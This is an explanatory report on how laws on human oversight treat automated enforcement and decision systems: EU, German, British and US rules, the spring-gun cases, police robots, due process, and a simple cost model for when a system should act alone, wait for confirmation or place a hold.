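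The AI Act does not require the two people to look at different evidence, so the rule might not have helped Angela Lipps, whose face resembled the suspect's. The two people must work separately, but a recital suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be sufficient, and a log does not show whether they talked to each other.

The two-person rule also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, such as a lock that lets a resident into a building. A mistake there usually has milder consequences, although it could leave a resident locked out at night.

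Much automated enforcement falls outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly systems on a list in the AI Act that covers areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. Software that catches students cheating in an exam is on the list, but an ordinary speed camera does not obviously fit any of the categories. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, so a European version would probably have fallen outside the AI Act but under the GDPR, which applies to both simple and advanced programs.

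Article 14 has the broadest justification of the European rules. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including harm from mistakes. A recital also connects human oversight with respect for human dignity and personal autonomy, which is closer to the moral argument for having people make decisions than anything in Recital 71 of the GDPR. But the duties concern how a system is designed and staffed, and none of them gives an individual the right to have a person decide.

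### When the AI Act's duties begin

Article 14 is not yet binding. The duties for most high-risk systems should have started on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
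|---|---|
| Systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as employment or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up the bodies needed to assess compliance, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. This is a fair reason for some delay, because a manufacturer can't easily prove that oversight of its system is effective before anyone has agreed how to test it.

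A bigger gap is that the duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. A public authority must make its older systems comply by 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. If a company installs software in November 2027 that disciplines its workers, and the design then stays much the same, Article 14 may never apply to that software.

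### Germany: no discretion, no official needed

Under section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

In German law, discretion means that the authority may choose what to do once the facts are clear. Suppose one law requires the city to withdraw a parking permit after three violations, and another only allows it to. Software could withdraw the permit under the first law, if another provision allowed automation. Under the second, an official would have to consider whether this permit holder should lose it. A margin of judgement applies at a different step, when the authority has to assess something like a person's suitability for a post, and the courts largely accept its assessment.

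The justification is that discretion requires somebody to weigh the individual case. This is the clearest legal version of the argument for mercy, and it means a person must decide before the action is taken. Section 35a doesn't depend on error rates because even a program that perfectly predicted what officials would do would not be exercising their discretion.

However, Section 35a does little to prevent a bad rule. Calculating a welfare debt normally involves no discretion, so a German parliament could have authorised a scheme like Robodebt without breaching the section. A legislature can also make automation lawful by changing "may" to "must" in a statute, but this removes the official's power to be lenient, which is a poor outcome for the people the discretion was meant to help.

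Two related German rules deal with information the machine lacks. An authority that uses automation must still consider relevant facts that the person has supplied and that the automatic process would not have found. Tax returns have a field for explaining anything unusual, and filling it in is a reason for an official to handle the case. This lets the taxpayer ask for a human before the decision instead of appealing afterwards.

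The field on the tax form creates little work because most people have nothing to explain. It would not suit every kind of enforcement, since a driver can't fill in a form before a camera photographs the car. But an agency that plans to reclaim a benefit could first send the person its calculation, ask whether anything is missing, and pass every reply to an official. Many of the people affected by Robodebt or MiDAS could have explained in one sentence that they had not been working in the weeks concerned. Section 35a doesn't apply to traffic fines, which fall under Germany's separate law on minor offences.

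### Britain moves the person to the end

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has now rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes the general prohibition on solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may now make them if it has any ordinary lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about these decisions and enable them to make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A stricter rule, close to the old one, still applies to decisions based on sensitive data.

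According to ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, all the act's provisions on data protection are now in force.

British ministers said the change would make responsible automation easier. The remaining safeguards all help the individual challenge a decision. Under the British act, review after the decision is normally enough, whereas the EU accepts that only under an exception.

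Suppose a retailer's software automatically bans customers it suspects of returning used goods, and the ban is serious enough for the law on automated decisions to apply. In the EU, an employee must make the decision unless an exception applies. In Britain, the retailer can let the software ban the customer and have a person review the ban if the customer asks. Customers who complain may be treated much the same in both places, but those who don't will get a human decision only in the EU.

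British law is clearer in one respect, because the statute now includes the test that European judges and regulators developed, under which a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. But ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, and a definition that included slight involvement would let companies avoid even the duty to provide later review.

The ICO expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload, enough independence to challenge the system, and a log of their overrides with reasons. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, much as airports test screeners with planted cases. These are sensible ways to find out whether a review is real, but an organisation that uses them for every decision may save little by automating.

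### The attempt to relax Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments to digital laws known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would reword the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

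There is a good argument for clarifying what "necessary" means in the contract exception. A person could make almost any decision given enough time, so under a strict reading the exception would apply to almost nothing. A bank that promises an answer to a loan application within a minute can't keep that promise if an employee has to read each application.

Because companies write the contracts, a platform could promise customers in its terms that it will remove suspected fraudsters immediately, then argue that automatic suspension is necessary to keep that promise. A suspended driver would still have the right to a human review, but only after losing income. A narrower rule could allow automation when the person has asked for a quick decision, as a loan applicant has, but not when the company is imposing a penalty.

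Governments in the Council, where the member states negotiate EU laws, seem to have resisted the change. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise draft no longer contained the changes to Article 22. EDRi had campaigned against those changes and regards the article as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

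The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission will then negotiate the final text, so the Commission's wording could still return. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 applies, including to Uber's appeal.

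## What do courts and legislatures require for punishment and physical force?

Long before computers, landowners protected their woods and sheds with spring guns, which fire when someone steps on a wire or opens a door. Courts therefore had to decide whether a device may injure someone when nobody is present to judge whether the force is warranted.

### Guns that fire by themselves

English judges at first tolerated spring guns. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, describe an 1820 case in which a trespasser stepped on the wire of a gun and got no damages, because he had known there were guns in the wood. The ruling caused such an outcry that seven years later Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns, except in a house at night. Bohlen and Burns think the ruling was wrong, because an owner who announces that he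 will shoot trespassers gains no right to shoot them, and a warning about a spring gun shouldn't give him one either.

The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned a farmhouse that had stood empty for about ten years. After repeated break-ins, they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun. A month later, Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the bedroom door and lost much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

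The court relied on the principle that owners may not use a mechanical device to do what they could not lawfully do in person. Edward Briney could not lawfully have shot a bottle thief if he had been standing in the bedroom, because the law places human safety above property. A more sophisticated gun would have been just as unlawful, even if it had correctly identified Katko as a thief looking for fruit jars.

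The lack of judgment matters more in the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Don Ceballos found pry marks on his garage door and mounted a loaded pistol behind it. Two unarmed boys, aged 16 and 15, came back while he was out. When the older boy forced the lock and pulled the door, the pistol fired, hitting him in the face. Ceballos appealed his conviction for assault with a deadly weapon, arguing that he could lawfully have fired the shot himself if he had been at home.

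The court unanimously rejected this. It said that someone who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". They also endanger children, firefighters and police officers. The Iowa court's list of earlier cases includes one in which such a device killed a Virginia policeman as he opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

Many American courts had excused the owner of a trap gun if the victim was somebody the owner could lawfully have shot in person. California refused to apply that exception in criminal cases, because guilt would then depend on luck, such as whether a murderer or a child opened the door. Ceballos would have lost even under the exception, since a burglary of an empty house threatened nobody's life.

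Bohlen and Burns, whom the California court cited, explain that the law may excuse an owner whose guard shoots a harmless visitor after honestly mistaking him for a dangerous burglar, but not an owner whose spring gun shoots the same visitor in the same circumstances. To justify deadly force, a person must have actually believed it was necessary and had good grounds for that belief, and a spring gun can't believe anything. Requiring an actual belief protects people like a confused neighbour at the wrong door, because someone on the spot might have noticed that he wasn't a burglar.

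### From spring guns to locks

The law gives owners much more freedom to use devices that cause little harm. A barbed-wire fence can't distinguish a thief from a lost walker, so it may scratch people whom the owner could not lawfully have touched. Bohlen and Burns accept this because the injuries are slight, people can usually see or expect the fence, and no owner can patrol a whole boundary. They therefore doubt that the principle the Iowa court later used applies to every device.

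The Texas Penal Code's *Use of Device to Protect Property* (2025) applies similar reasoning. It allows an owner to use a protective device if it is not designed to kill or seriously injure and the owner doesn't know it creates a substantial risk of doing so. Its use must also be reasonable given what the owner reasonably believes about the circumstances "when he installs the device". A person still has to judge whether the force is reasonable, but can do so once, before the device acts.

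This suits a ticket gate or a locked shed, but it suits an alcohol interlock less well. The Texas statute concerns only property, and Bohlen and Burns defended the fence on the assumption that its mistakes would be minor. An interlock could lead to a driver's death by preventing escape from an attacker.

Locking people in is more serious than locking them out. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306* explains that state law permits confining a person to protect property, but the person must be released as soon as that can be done without endangering the property, unless they are under arrest. If a shop's doors locked automatically around a suspected shoplifter, the initial confinement might be lawful, but the shop could hardly meet the release requirement unless someone came quickly to open them.

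Some of the objections in *Ceballos* would not apply to a machine with better judgment. Blackman (2012), in *We Robot*, records a conference discussion in which the law professor Mary Anne Franks raised the case as an example of enforcement without mercy. Woodrow Hartzog asked whether the law requires mercy or only an explicit allowance for tolerance. A programmer could write such an allowance into the system. Unlike a spring gun, a security robot might warn an intruder, recognise a child and refrain from using force when nobody was in danger.

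A robot capable of judgment still would not have helped the Brineys, because it is unlawful to shoot someone to protect fruit jars. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, recognises that the case is relevant to modern machines. Even where deadly force would be lawful, a legislature would have to say whose belief about the intruder counts if the robot fires while its owner is asleep. The owner would have no such belief, and the programmer would not know of either person. Relying on the robot's judgment before the law has settled this would be a serious risk for the owner and a greater one for visitors.

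### Police robots and autonomous weapons

The law professor Elizabeth Joh sees the same gap in the law on police force, which "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats". She was commenting, in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions*, on a 2016 incident in which Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The robot changed the officers' distance from the threat, but they decided to kill him and controlled it remotely, so a person had approved the force before it took effect. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, accepts that lethal force by remote control can be constitutional, but treats fully autonomous force as a separate issue that the United States is far from ready to contemplate.

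California law requires local elected bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, including robots. At the end of November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a draft policy that would have let police use remote-controlled robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other force option. Police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but might attach explosives. An amendment allowed only a few senior officers to authorise such an attack. After strong public opposition, the supervisors unanimously reversed themselves on 6 December and sent the question back to a committee, according to FindLaw. The policy they approved instead barred deadly force by robot for the time being.

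Even the permissive draft therefore required a person to confirm beforehand. Opponents wanted police not to have the weapon at all, so a more careful approval procedure would not have satisfied them. North Dakota had already restricted the type of weapon in 2015, when it banned lethal weapons on police drones but not less harmful ones.

Requiring an officer's approval also assumes that the officer can judge a threat. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* points out that American courts defer to officers' suspicions because judges credit them with special training and experience. If officers increasingly rely on software to decide who looks suspicious, they may lose the skill that justifies this deference. After years of approving a machine's alerts, an officer may not be much better than an ordinary citizen at rejecting a bad one.

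In war, the corresponding idea is meaningful human control. Definitions vary, but the person responsible should understand the weapon, target and circumstances well enough to make a real decision about the attack, and should be able to prevent or stop it where possible. No treaty specifically requires this. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 states wanted a new law, but that on 21 November 2026 Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The parties settled for a mandate to work out an instrument that may not be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) calls this outcome a "minimal consensus". A treaty under this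 convention would govern armed conflict and leave ordinary policing to national law.

### Notice, a hearing and a reason

Decisions to impose fines or withdraw benefits rarely have to be made within seconds, so the law can require more procedure. The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This usually means that before imposing a penalty, the government must tell people what it intends to do and why, and give them a chance to respond before an impartial decision-maker. Courts also need a record of the reasons for a decision so they can review it.

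*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) shows that automation can damage each of these protections. Computer systems in California and Texas had cut off public benefits without telling recipients beforehand. Systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each step, so recipients couldn't find out what to challenge. A hearing might not help much if the hearing officer assumed the computer was right. Officers generally have to step aside if they have a personal stake in a case, but not if they trust computers too much.

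Citron recommends that agencies require audit trails, teach hearing officers about automation bias, and make them explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies should also test their software on invented cases and usually publish the code. Citron would leave decisions that call for discretion to people, and treats the word "may" in a statute as a warning against automating. Germany adopted a similar limit nine years later in its rule on automated official decisions.

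Cost makes these protections harder to win in court. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, judges deciding whether to require an extra safeguard weigh what the person stands to lose, how much the safeguard would reduce mistakes, and the burden on the government. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why a program wrongly cut one woman's benefits by $3,000. That looks wasteful if a court considers only her case, but if the same fault has cost 2,000 people $3,000 each, finding it would save them $6 million.

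Citron argues that courts should count all these cases. A school that must hold a full hearing before every suspension pays for each hearing, which is why the Supreme Court refused in 1975 to require full hearings for short suspensions. A software correction, however, costs little to repeat. This is a strong argument for investigating the program, but it is less helpful to someone whose problem comes from an unusual fact that affects nobody else.

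Due process also affects whether later review is enough. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), prison guards carelessly lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by post. The Supreme Court held that a chance to claim compensation afterwards was enough, because the state could not have predicted the loss and held a hearing first. A government might make the same argument about a software error. Citron argues that programming mistakes are common, so officials can expect them and provide a hearing before anybody loses a benefit. An agency that sends out thousands of automated decisions knows that some will be wrong, even if it cannot predict which line of code will be at fault.

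Courts have since accepted parts of this approach without adopting it as a general rule. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled that a formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process, and required the state to test it regularly. In 2017 a judge allowed a due-process claim by Houston teachers to proceed. They risked losing their jobs over performance scores that a private company calculated by a secret method, and they had no meaningful way to check them. The judge was willing to let the company keep its method secret, but the school district might then have had to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district later settled.

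Courts have allowed more secrecy in national security. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that people on the American No Fly List had no adequate way to challenge their inclusion. The government then began telling some of them whether they were on the list and, when it thought disclosure was safe, some of its reasons. In 2019 an appeals court accepted the revised procedure for the plaintiffs in that case. Citron had warned that officials would study a no-fly program if it let a terrorist board but probably not if it flagged a four-year-old. Giving people reasons they can contest is one way to expose mistaken flags.

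None of this requires a person to approve every automated decision. An agency can satisfy much of what due process requires by sending a clear notice, waiting, and holding a hearing for anyone who asks. But Michigan's false fraud findings suggest that many people who don't ask for a hearing have a valid defense.

### Who approves a camera ticket

American traffic-camera laws often go further and require a person to review the photograph before a ticket is issued. California allows a red-light ticket to go out only after law enforcement has reviewed and approved it. For New York City's speed cameras, a technician employed by the city inspects the images and signs a sworn certificate, which serves as evidence of the violation. In Florida, a trained traffic enforcement officer decides whether to issue a ticket.

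Florida's courts had to decide how much of that officer's work a city could give to a private company. In the city of Hollywood, a contractor screened the images and sent likely violations to an officer. If the officer clicked "accept", the contractor's computer produced a ticket with the officer's electronic signature. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the city had handed over too much of its authority. But four years later, in a different case, the Florida Supreme Court allowed contractors to sort images under a city's written guidelines as long as a trained officer decides whether to issue each ticket.

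The later ruling is workable because someone has to remove the useless photographs, and that person need not be a police officer. But it regulates who decides more than how carefully they decide, so an officer who clicked "accept" after two seconds would still comply.

The Netherlands relies more on later review. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described in 2002 how computers handled most camera fines from the photograph to the letter, while staff dealt mainly with exceptions. The car's owner can appeal to a prosecutor and then to a judge. Like a New York camera ticket, the ordinary Dutch fine goes to the owner and is not a criminal conviction. The two penalties are similar enough that severity alone can't explain why New York checks every case beforehand and the Netherlands does not.

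### Matches on a passenger list

When police computers search airline bookings for suspects, the EU requires a person to review the results before anyone acts on them. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger name records, which include travel dates, payment details and contact information, to a special unit in each country. Computers compare the records with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people involved in terrorism or serious crime. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scheme in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), after a Belgian human rights group challenged it.

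The court upheld the directive but limited it to what was strictly necessary. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a press release on the ruling, explains that a country may not apply the directive to all flights within the EU, for example, unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat. According to figures the judges had for 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six of the computers' matches turned out to be wrong when people reviewed them. As with phone cameras in Queensland, the software was searching a very large number of innocent people for a few real cases.

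A person must therefore examine each match individually before the authorities take any action that harms the passenger. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that countries must also give reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking a match, and that passengers must be able to learn enough about a decision to choose whether to challenge it in court. If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the reviewer's conclusion should normally prevail. The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the search criteria without human review.

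This rule is better than a bare instruction to have someone check because it includes objective criteria. A reviewer can compare the match with them, and a court can later ask whether the reviewer did so. How useful the criteria are depends on the type of match. A date of birth may show that the computer has confused two people with the same name. But if the computer flags a woman because she paid cash for a one-way ticket, the reviewer can confirm the payment and still not know whether she is a terrorist.

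### How early the person comes in

The law generally requires a person to be involved earlier when the act is graver and harder to undo. A fence requires human judgment only when the owner puts it up. Confinement may begin automatically, but someone must be available to end it. A deadly shot normally requires a person who is there to judge the threat, because no appeal can reverse it. The same principle helps explain why the Supreme Court held in 1970 that welfare recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop, since someone with no other income can't get by while waiting to be repaid.

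Camera tickets don't fit this pattern well. A person checks a $50 fine in New York before it goes out, yet nobody approves an alcohol interlock's refusal to start a car, even though that refusal can do much more harm. Delaying the fine does little harm, but making the interlock wait may defeat its purpose. Issuing the fine also means accusing someone of an offence, whereas the interlock involves no finding of guilt. Deciding whether a system should wait therefore requires weighing how serious and reversible its action is against the harm that could occur during the delay.

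The English law of 1827 is an older exception. It banned spring guns almost everywhere but allowed them inside a house between sunset and sunrise, when the people they protected were likely to be asleep. Parliament let a lethal device fire without a person's decision where it thought nobody could respond in time. That justification is much weaker if an alarm can wake the householder.

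## How can one decide whether a given system should wait?

Waiting for a person is worthwhile if the wrongful actions that person would stop would do more harm than the delay. A simple model illustrates this by putting all the losses on one scale, which makes them easier to compare. Its numbers don't describe any real system.

### The cost of acting, waiting and doing nothing

Suppose a system has just triggered. The model uses these quantities:

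- p is the chance that the trigger is correct.
- H is the harm that a correct action prevents.
- W is the harm that a wrongful action does.
- d is the share of H that happens while the system waits for a reviewer.
- q is the share of wrongful actions that the reviewer stops.
- r is the share of correct actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake.
- c is the cost of a review.

If the system acts alone, the only loss comes from wrongful actions, so the expected loss per trigger is:

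(1 − p) × W

If nobody acts at all, the expected loss is the harm that a correct action would have prevented:

p × H

Under prior confirmation, the reviewer misses a share 1 − q of the wrongful actions. When the trigger is correct, a share d of the harm happens during the wait. In a share r of those cases the reviewer then blocks the action, so the rest of the harm happens too. Adding the cost of the review gives:

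(1 − p)(1 − q)W + p[d + r(1 − d)]H + c

The table applies these formulas to three imaginary systems. A platform suspends accounts it suspects of fraud. An industrial press locks when its sensors indicate that a worker has broken the rule against reaching past the guard. A railway station's doors trap anyone the cameras identify as a knife attacker. In every row, the reviewer stops 80 percent of wrongful actions, blocks 5 percent of correct ones and costs 1 unit.

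| System | p | H | W | d | Act alone | Confirm first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | 0.8 | 60 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 12 | 48 |
| Emergency lock on a press | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.9 | 25 | 459 | 500 |
| Station doors | 0.05 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 950 | 236 | 50 |

The platform should have a person confirm each suspension, because fraud does only a tenth of its damage during the review and a wrongful suspension is serious enough to be worth checking for. If the other numbers stay the same, confirmation is better than letting the system act alone even if the reviewer stops only 40 percent of the wrongful suspensions.

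The press should lock at once, even though half of its triggers are false, because the worker's hand would already be in the press by the time a reviewer answered. Waiting for confirmation would make sense only if a needless stop did more than about 1,100 units of harm, which is more than the injury the lock prevents.

The station should not install its doors. Human confirmation cuts the expected loss from 950 to 236, but without the system the expected loss is only 50. The reviewer would have to stop 99.6 percent of the wrongful actions to make the system worth having. Ben Green worried about this kind of system, which people accept because somebody is there to correct it.

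Hartzog and colleagues would compensate for automating one stage of enforcement by keeping human work at another. Under the model, the stage at which people do the work seems to matter more than how much of it they do. Having a person approve each stop would make the press more dangerous and would not make the station doors acceptable.

The formulas also give a minimum accuracy for any system that acts alone. Acting is better than doing nothing only if p is greater than W / (W + H). If a wrongful action does as much harm as a correct one prevents, more than half of the triggers must be correct. If one follows Blackstone and counts a wrongful action as ten times worse, the minimum rises to about 91 percent.

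### Sorting triggers by confidence

A single system can treat its triggers differently, because some are more reliable than others. With the platform's values for harm and review, the best choice depends on p as follows:

| Chance that the trigger is correct | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 29% | Leave the account alone |
| 29% to 89% | Ask a person first |
| Above 89% | Suspend automatically |

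The EDPS wants automated systems to give operators confidence scores and pass unclear cases to them, such as a welfare claim in which two income records conflict. Reviewers can then spend their time on the doubtful cases. The EDPS also cautions that a system may go ahead even when its confidence score is very low, because it has no built-in way to hand the case over.

This only works if the scores are roughly right. About nine in ten of the triggers that the software rates at 90 percent should be correct. If the scores were as misleading as the one in the Baltimore County lawsuit allegedly was, the platform would suspend innocent users before anyone had checked.

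### Trying the model on a car

American figures give a rough value for each correct stop by a universal alcohol lock. Drunk driving killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, and there are an estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year, so about one episode in 10,000 leads to a death. At $13 million for each death avoided, close to the value that American transport officials use, a correct stop is worth about $1,300.

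Suppose a wrongful stop costs a sober driver $150 in taxi fares and lost time. The lock then does more good than harm if more than about 10 percent of its triggers are correct. At the national rate of drunk driving, a detector that wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000 would meet that threshold, because about 36 percent of its triggers would be correct. A detector that wrongly stops one in 100 would fall short, with only about 5 percent of its triggers correct.

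But suppose also that one wrongful stop in 10,000 leads to a death, perhaps because the driver can't get away from a fire. This adds $1,300 to the average cost of a wrongful stop. More than half of the triggers would then have to be correct, so even the better detector would not be accurate enough.

The estimate is rough because it ignores injuries and the price of the equipment, and assumes that sober drivers would have had none of those crashes. Still, it shows that the most important facts are how often a sensor is wrong and how often a stranded driver would come to serious harm. Carmakers can measure the first, but nobody knows the second, and the answer could depend on it.

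### What the arithmetic leaves out

The reviewer's success rate, q, falls with overwork and with trust in the machine. If the platform's reviewers stopped only 30 percent of wrongful suspensions, confirmation would result in a loss of about 22 units per trigger, more than the 20 units with no reviewer. An agency should therefore measure q with planted cases before relying on a figure like 80 percent.

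The value of p must also account for cases where the reading is correct but the action is wrongful, such as when an alcohol lock strands a woman fleeing an attacker. A laboratory test of the sensor will not count these cases.

The person who chooses values for H and W is rarely someone the system will stop. A platform may know exactly how much it loses to fraud but have only a vague idea of how much a seller loses from a suspension. The average loss can also hide a few people who lose far more than everyone else.

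A more basic problem is that, under the model, a large enough benefit can justify anything. If the harm that the station doors could prevent rose from 1,000 to 20,000 units, acting alone would become the best choice in the table, with an expected loss of 950 against 1,000 for doing nothing. Yet 19 of every 20 people the doors trapped would still be innocent. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be confined on such weak evidence will reject that result, however high H is.

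Legal and moral limits should therefore come before the calculation. If the law requires a person to decide, as German law does for official decisions involving discretion, a favourable calculation doesn't remove that requirement. The model is more useful for choosing among the arrangements these limits allow.

### Act now, check soon

A system can also place an interim hold, which means it acts at once and a person checks the action soon afterwards. A bank might freeze a suspicious payment for two hours while an employee looks at it, instead of either sending the money or closing the account.

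To add holds to the model, let e be the share of W that a person suffers before a reviewer lifts a wrongful hold. If the hold fully prevents the harm while it lasts, the expected loss is:

(1 − p)(1 − q + qe)W + pr(1 − d)H + c

For the platform, if e is 0.1, the expected loss from a hold is about 9 units, compared with 12 for prior confirmation. The hold is better as long as a wrongly suspended user suffers less than 30 percent of the full harm before the reviewer lifts it. Above 30 percent, the platform should wait for the reviewer before suspending the user.

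A narrower hold makes e smaller. An online marketplace that suspects a seller of fraud could delay payouts but let the seller keep trading, so an honest seller would lose little. A ride-hailing driver locked out of the app can't earn from it, and restoring the account later doesn't recover the lost fares. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive rules out automatic holds on platform workers' accounts anyway.

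A hold also needs enough reviewers. Suppose a platform places 100 holds a day and its staff can check 80. After 30 days, 600 accounts are waiting. A newly suspended user, whose hold should have lasted an hour, is then penalized for more than a week without a decision.

One remedy is a deadline after which the hold ends unless a person has confirmed it. Some fraudsters would then get their accounts back, but much of the loss would fall on the platform, which decides how many reviewers to hire. If holds continue until somebody reviews them, understaffing harms the users instead, and the platform has little reason to fix it.

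Ending a hold doesn't always undo its effects. A traveller held at an airport gate for 20 minutes may miss a flight. In Baltimore County, reviewers withdrew the alert within about two minutes, but the principal had already seen it. A designer who wants a reversible hold has to check what other people or systems will do as soon as it begins.

### A car that lets the driver insist

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from road signs, maps or both and helps the driver keep to it. The driver must be able to override every version and switch it off for the current journey, according to the road safety campaign group ETSC in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*.

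The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets a carmaker choose between a system that only warns a speeding driver and one that holds the speed down, mainly by reducing engine power. Drivers can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and the carmaker may not make them push it all the way to the floor. The control then stays off until, for example, the car is back at the limit, the limit drops, or the driver's foot has been off the pedal for more than six seconds. Drivers can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

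The override is generous partly because the system can be wrong quite often. To pass its road test, it must identify the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the distance, so it could be wrong for 40 kilometres of the standard 400-kilometre route. The regulation mentions missing and vandalised signs, bad weather and complicated rules as causes of error, and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the real limit.

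A device this easy to override won't stop anyone who is determined to speed. It mainly helps drivers who haven't noticed their speed, because they now have to press the accelerator harder on purpose to go faster. In the model's terms, the override greatly reduces the harm from a wrongful action, but it also means that a correct action prevents less harm. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a device in everybody's car.

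The regulation also provides a way to measure how much speed control is lost by allowing overrides. Carmakers must report how long or how far people drive with the system switched off, and how much they drive with the limit overridden. These figures are totals, so they don't show what a particular driver did, but a very high override rate would suggest either that drivers ignore the system or that it often gets the limit wrong.

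### Limiters for repeat offenders

American states are fitting a stricter version to the cars of people with bad speeding records. Washington, DC, passed a law in 2024, Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025, and six more states did so in 2026, according to *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026) by Families for Safe Streets, a campaign group of crash survivors and bereaved families.

Fines don't stop everyone from speeding. *New York advocates and lawmakers honored for work on speed-limiter law* (2026) mentions a New York City police officer who stayed on the force after receiving 527 speeding tickets. Suspending a licence often fails too. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 70 percent of people with suspended licences keep driving. The realistic alternative to a speed limiter is therefore often an unlicensed driver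 in an unrestricted car, so comparing the limiter with doing nothing or with perfect obedience to a suspension would be misleading.

Under a Virginia programme that started on 1 July 2026, judges can order a speed limiter for people convicted of driving at more than 100 mph. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, an alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

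Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*, reports that the override lets a driver exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, and that it can be used twice between starting the engine and turning it off. Each use gains the driver about 220 feet. On a road with a 45 mph limit, using both would get a patient to hospital less than seven seconds sooner. The override may help someone merge into traffic, but it is nearly useless in a medical emergency.

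The override doesn't help much with the device's own mistakes either. Hurd reports that some of the roughly 100 drivers with limiters have found that the device places the car on the wrong road. If a car is on a 65 mph highway and the device registers a nearby street with a 35 mph limit, the override would presumably allow 40 mph for half a minute. That would still be dangerously slow, and the override would run out while the mistake continued.

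The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires speed limiters to work accurately without supervision and not impede safe driving. Manufacturers must also offer a 24-hour telephone line, but a driver surrounded by faster traffic can't wait for someone to answer. A better design would have one override for emergencies and another for a wrong speed limit. The second could stay on until the device found the correct road, and a reviewer could check the recorded location later.

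Washington State chose a different restriction. Its speed limiters must let the driver exceed the limit up to three times each calendar month, subject to another section of the traffic code. The requirement to fit them starts in January 2029, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. Three uses may be plenty for emergencies, but a driver who has used them all by the tenth has none left if a child falls ill on the twentieth.

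Alternatively, a system could let people override it as often as they need and ask them to explain afterwards. Virginia's devices keep an electronic log that the agency running the programme can receive within 24 hours, so officials there could review each use. Washington's law keeps most of the data with the device company unless a court orders otherwise. This protects drivers' privacy but leaves nobody routinely checking whether an override was justified, so a fixed allowance is an understandable substitute.

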